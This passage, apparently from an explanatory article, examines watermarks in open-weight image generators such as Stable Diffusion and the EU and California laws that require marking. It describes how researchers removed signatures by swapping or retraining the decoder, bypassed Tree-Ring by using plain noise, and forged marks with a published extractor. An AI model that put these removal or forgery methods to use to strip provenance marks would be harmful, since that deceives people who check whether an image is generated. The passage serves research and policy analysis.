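Both of these edits had reduced dwtDct's bit accuracy to about the level of guessing. Stable Signature did worse at inpainting when the program kept only the filled-in area from the model and took the rest from the original photograph, with a bit accuracy of 0.89 before any further editing.

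A developer can also give each customer a decoder with a different signature and trace pictures back to the customer. Fernandez and colleagues estimate that, with 100,000 customers, the extractor would identify the right one for 98% of unedited pictures and 40% of heavily edited ones. With WOUAF, a method from 2024, developers train one additional network that turns a user's identifier into adjustments to the decoder's weights, so they don't have to retrain the decoder for every user. Both schemes suit a company that hands out copies to registered customers. With an ordinary public download, everyone gets the same file, so a signature in it can identify only the model.

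### Replacing or retraining the decoder

CompVis released Stable Diffusion with an unsigned decoder, and Stability AI did the same with later versions. If CompVis had signed its decoder, the early diffusers pipelines would have produced watermarked pictures without any work by Hugging Face. The unsigned files are still in circulation, so anyone who receives a signed decoder for the same model can load the original instead.

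The public release of Stable Diffusion's original encoder and decoder also makes the signature easier to remove from finished pictures. Fernandez and colleagues found that passing a signed picture through the model's original encoder and decoder erased the signature with little visible damage. They considered access to the original decoder a demanding assumption because a developer doesn't need to distribute it, but Stable Diffusion's is already public. Stable Signature is therefore a better fit for a new model with its own latent format, whose developer never publishes an unsigned decoder.

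Even then, users can retrain the decoder. Fernandez and colleagues tried this and reported that the pictures visibly deteriorated before the signature was gone. In *Stable Signature is Unstable*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had much more success removing the signature from a signed version of Stable Diffusion 2.1. More than 94% of the pictures escaped detection, and bit accuracy fell below 66%, compared with the 99% Fernandez and colleagues measured on their own model.

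A 66% reading means about 32 matching bits out of 48. Roughly one unmarked picture in 70 would score that high by chance, so a platform could not act on such a score. The signature may not have disappeared completely, though. If many pictures from one source averaged 66%, an investigator might still suspect they came from a retrained copy of a signed model.

Removing the signature reduced image quality only slightly. Hu and colleagues measured the change partly with PSNR, which expresses the pixel differences between two pictures in decibels, with higher values for closer matches. Their pictures had a PSNR of about 29.5 against the signed versions. Fernandez and colleagues had reported 30 between signed and unsigned pictures, so removing the signature changed the pictures about as much as adding it had. Hu and colleagues also report an FID below 27.5. FID compares the overall statistics of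 two sets of pictures, and lower is better. It tends to be high for small samples, and they used only 100 pictures, so the figure is hard to compare with those in other papers.

Retraining the decoder took 14 minutes on one graphics processor when the model's encoder was public, and about six days when it was not. Withholding the encoder would slow people down, but users need it to edit existing pictures. Only one person has to do the retraining, because they can share the resulting decoder.

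*Robustness of Watermarking on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) supports the finding about retraining. The watermarks in that study withstood direct edits to finished pictures, but not attacks that fine-tuned the model (trained it further on new data).

### Marks in the starting noise and the denoiser

Tree-Ring places a pattern in the random noise from which the model builds a picture, rather than relying on the decoder. A detector later runs the generation process backwards to estimate that noise. This held up better than dwtDct against editing, but the noise comes from the program, not the weights. Hu and colleagues point out that users who run the model themselves can start from ordinary random noise, which leaves the picture unmarked. A developer writing a new pipeline would probably do the same without thinking about it, since the model needs only ordinary noise, and Tree-Ring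 would then have been lost in the same way as the call to put_watermark.

Other researchers put the mark into the denoising network, which removes the noise step by step. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, this network has about ten times as many parameters as the decoder, so it takes more computation to retrain and is much harder to replace. But hobbyists usually fine-tune this network when they add a new style or character to a model, and that may erase the signature. A signature in the decoder should survive such fine-tuning, which normally leaves the decoder unchanged.

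SleeperMark, published in 2025, addresses this forgetting by training the denoiser to keep the watermark separate from the concepts it can draw. The paper reports that the watermark survived common kinds of fine-tuning in tests on Stable Diffusion and on DeepFloyd IF, a model that works on pixels instead of latents. But the watermark appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger phrase. A model's owner can use the phrase to show that someone else's product is based on the model. Pictures from ordinary prompts carry no mark, so SleeperMark doesn't help people tell whether a picture on a website came from the model.

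Some of the newest work concerns forgery instead of removal. *CSGuard* (2026) proposes a watermark that is harder to copy onto other pictures. Stable Signature can also be forged, because someone with the extractor can use it to add a signature to a genuine photograph. Fernandez and colleagues therefore advise keeping the extractor private, but they published one themselves, and Hu and colleagues used it in their tests.

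### What the EU requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate images, sound, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers of systems placed on the market before that date until 2 December 2026 to comply.

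Providers who release a system under a free and open-source licence must also comply with Article 50(2). However, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) explain in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* that the article covers AI systems and not the models inside them. A model becomes a system when someone adds components such as a user interface. Stability AI therefore had a duty under the article for DreamStudio, the website where it ran the models itself, but not for a bare file of weights.

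A web UI such as InvokeAI is an interface built around a model, so its developers could count as providers. It is less clear whether this applies to volunteers, because the Act mostly covers products supplied in the course of a commercial activity. People who only use a system have no duty under this article to mark their pictures.

The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes how providers can comply. Signatories commit to marking images with both digitally signed metadata, stored in the file alongside the picture, and an invisible watermark in the picture itself. They must also offer a way to detect the marks, normally free of charge. An online service is enough, so a provider could use Stable Signature without publishing the extractor.

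The Code has three provisions that affect open-weight models:

- It encourages the developers of models to build in a watermark, but does not oblige them to. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) notes that the first draft would have made this binding on developers who signed.
- Signatories normally have to prohibit users from removing metadata marks. For open-source releases, a note in the documentation that advises against removal is sufficient.
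- Signatories must protect the secret key that signs the metadata, except where this is impossible, for example when the program runs on the user's own computer.

A company could follow the Code and still publish unmarked weights, as long as its own systems marked their output. Black Forest Labs, which makes FLUX, has signed the part for providers, as have Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *Strong backing for Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026). Neither Stability AI nor Hugging Face was on the list in September 2026, but providers can comply with the law in other ways.

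### What California requires

The *California AI Transparency Act* also took effect on 2 August 2026, after an amendment, AB 853, delayed it by seven months. It applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in the state and has more than a million monthly users. These providers must offer a free detection tool and put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio. The disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", again as far as technically feasible.

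Stable Diffusion's old watermark probably wouldn't meet this standard, because ordinary editing easily destroys it. It also lacks some of the required information. Where feasible and reasonable, the disclosure should provide, either directly or through a link, the names of the provider and the system, the date and time, and a unique identifier. A signature in the decoder is the same in every picture, so it can't record when a picture was made. A developer who relied on Stable Signature would have to supply the date another way or argue that doing so was not feasible.

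The Act also requires a provider that licenses its system to another company to include a contract term obliging the licensee to keep the disclosure working. If the provider learns that a licensee has disabled the disclosure, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. This is workable between two companies that know each other, but the developer of an open-weight model often doesn't know who has downloaded it, and revoking a licence doesn't delete the downloaded file.

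From 1 January 2027, AB 853 will prohibit hosting platforms from knowingly offering a system that does not place the required disclosures, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Hosting platforms are websites and applications, such as Hugging Face, that let Californians download a system's source code or model weights. Unlike the EU's Code, the rule could pressure developers to put the watermark into the weights, because they would have fewer places to publish if a platform removed unmarked models.

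The rule's reach depends on two points of interpretation. The first is whether a weights file complies if only an accompanying script adds the disclosure, as with Stable Diffusion. The second is whether the rule covers models from small developers, who have no duty to add disclosures. If it does, Hugging Face might have to examine a very large number of hobbyists' models.

### How many image generators added a mark

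In *Missing the Mark*, Rijsbosch and colleagues checked 50 widely used image generators before these duties applied. They chose the systems from search results, Apple's App Store and the most popular models and demos on Hugging Face. They made at least two pictures with each system and looked for metadata, known watermarks and other machine-readable marks. They also read the documentation and any available code.

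They found machine-readable marking in 19 systems, or 38%. Twelve used metadata, which is easy to remove, and eight used an invisible watermark; one used both. In five of the 19, only some of the test pictures had a mark.

| Kind of system | Systems | With some marking |
|---|---|---|
| Company running its own model | 10 | 8 |
| App or website using a model through another company's service | 15 | 6 |
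| Model or demo on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
| App or website offering others' models under its own brand | 15 | 3 |

Six of the eight invisible watermarks came from the open-source library that Stability AI and Black Forest Labs use. The providers of those six systems did not mention the watermark and may have inherited it with someone else's code. Many other systems built on the same companies' models had no detectable mark. The researchers found none in pictures from the versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and SDXL hosted on Hugging Face, which fits the SDXL user's suspicion that the hosted service left it out.

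The 38% is a share of systems, and the share of marked pictures was probably higher, because ChatGPT and Gemini both marked their output and have far more users than most of the apps in the sample. The researchers may also have missed watermarks that companies keep secret, and weak ones that saving or compression had destroyed. Providers have since had strong reasons to add marks, because violating Article 50 can cost them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

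### Whether defaults are worth requiring

Rijsbosch and colleagues want developers to build robust watermarks into their models. A few companies supply the models behind most of the smaller apps they examined, so regulators would have fewer firms to supervise. App makers would no longer have to remember to add a watermark, and leaving it out would take a deliberate step. The researchers also want platforms such as Hugging Face to enforce this for the models they host. Fernandez and colleagues also hoped developers would watermark their models before release. Many tools seem to have lost Stable Diffusion's watermark because nobody copied it over, which supports the case for putting it in the model.

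The objection to default watermarks is that they miss the people who matter most. Rijsbosch and colleagues concede much of this. They expect it to be extremely difficult to protect society from people with malicious intent, since anyone can download capable models and run them at home. Hu and colleagues support the objection on technical grounds, because they regard a robust watermark for open-weight models as an unsolved problem. Neither group concludes that governments should stop requiring marks. Slaughter and May adds that the law leaves open who is liable when someone strips the mark from a deepfake and spreads it.

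How much the objection matters depends on what people use the watermark for. A company that filters generated pictures out of its training data benefits from every additional marked picture and loses little if a few deceivers escape. The objection matters more to a newspaper checking a suspicious photograph. Suppose that in-weights watermarks raised the share of Stable Diffusion pictures with a readable mark from 10% to 90%, and that a picture was equally likely to have come from Stable Diffusion or a camera. Finding no mark would then lower the probability that it came from Stable Diffusion from 50% to about 9%, compared with about 47% when only 10% were marked.

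That calculation is valid only if the picture's maker kept the default. A forger would use an unmarked decoder, so a missing mark is no evidence of whether a picture is forged. If the newspaper used the 9% figure anyway, better defaults would make it more likely to believe a forgery.
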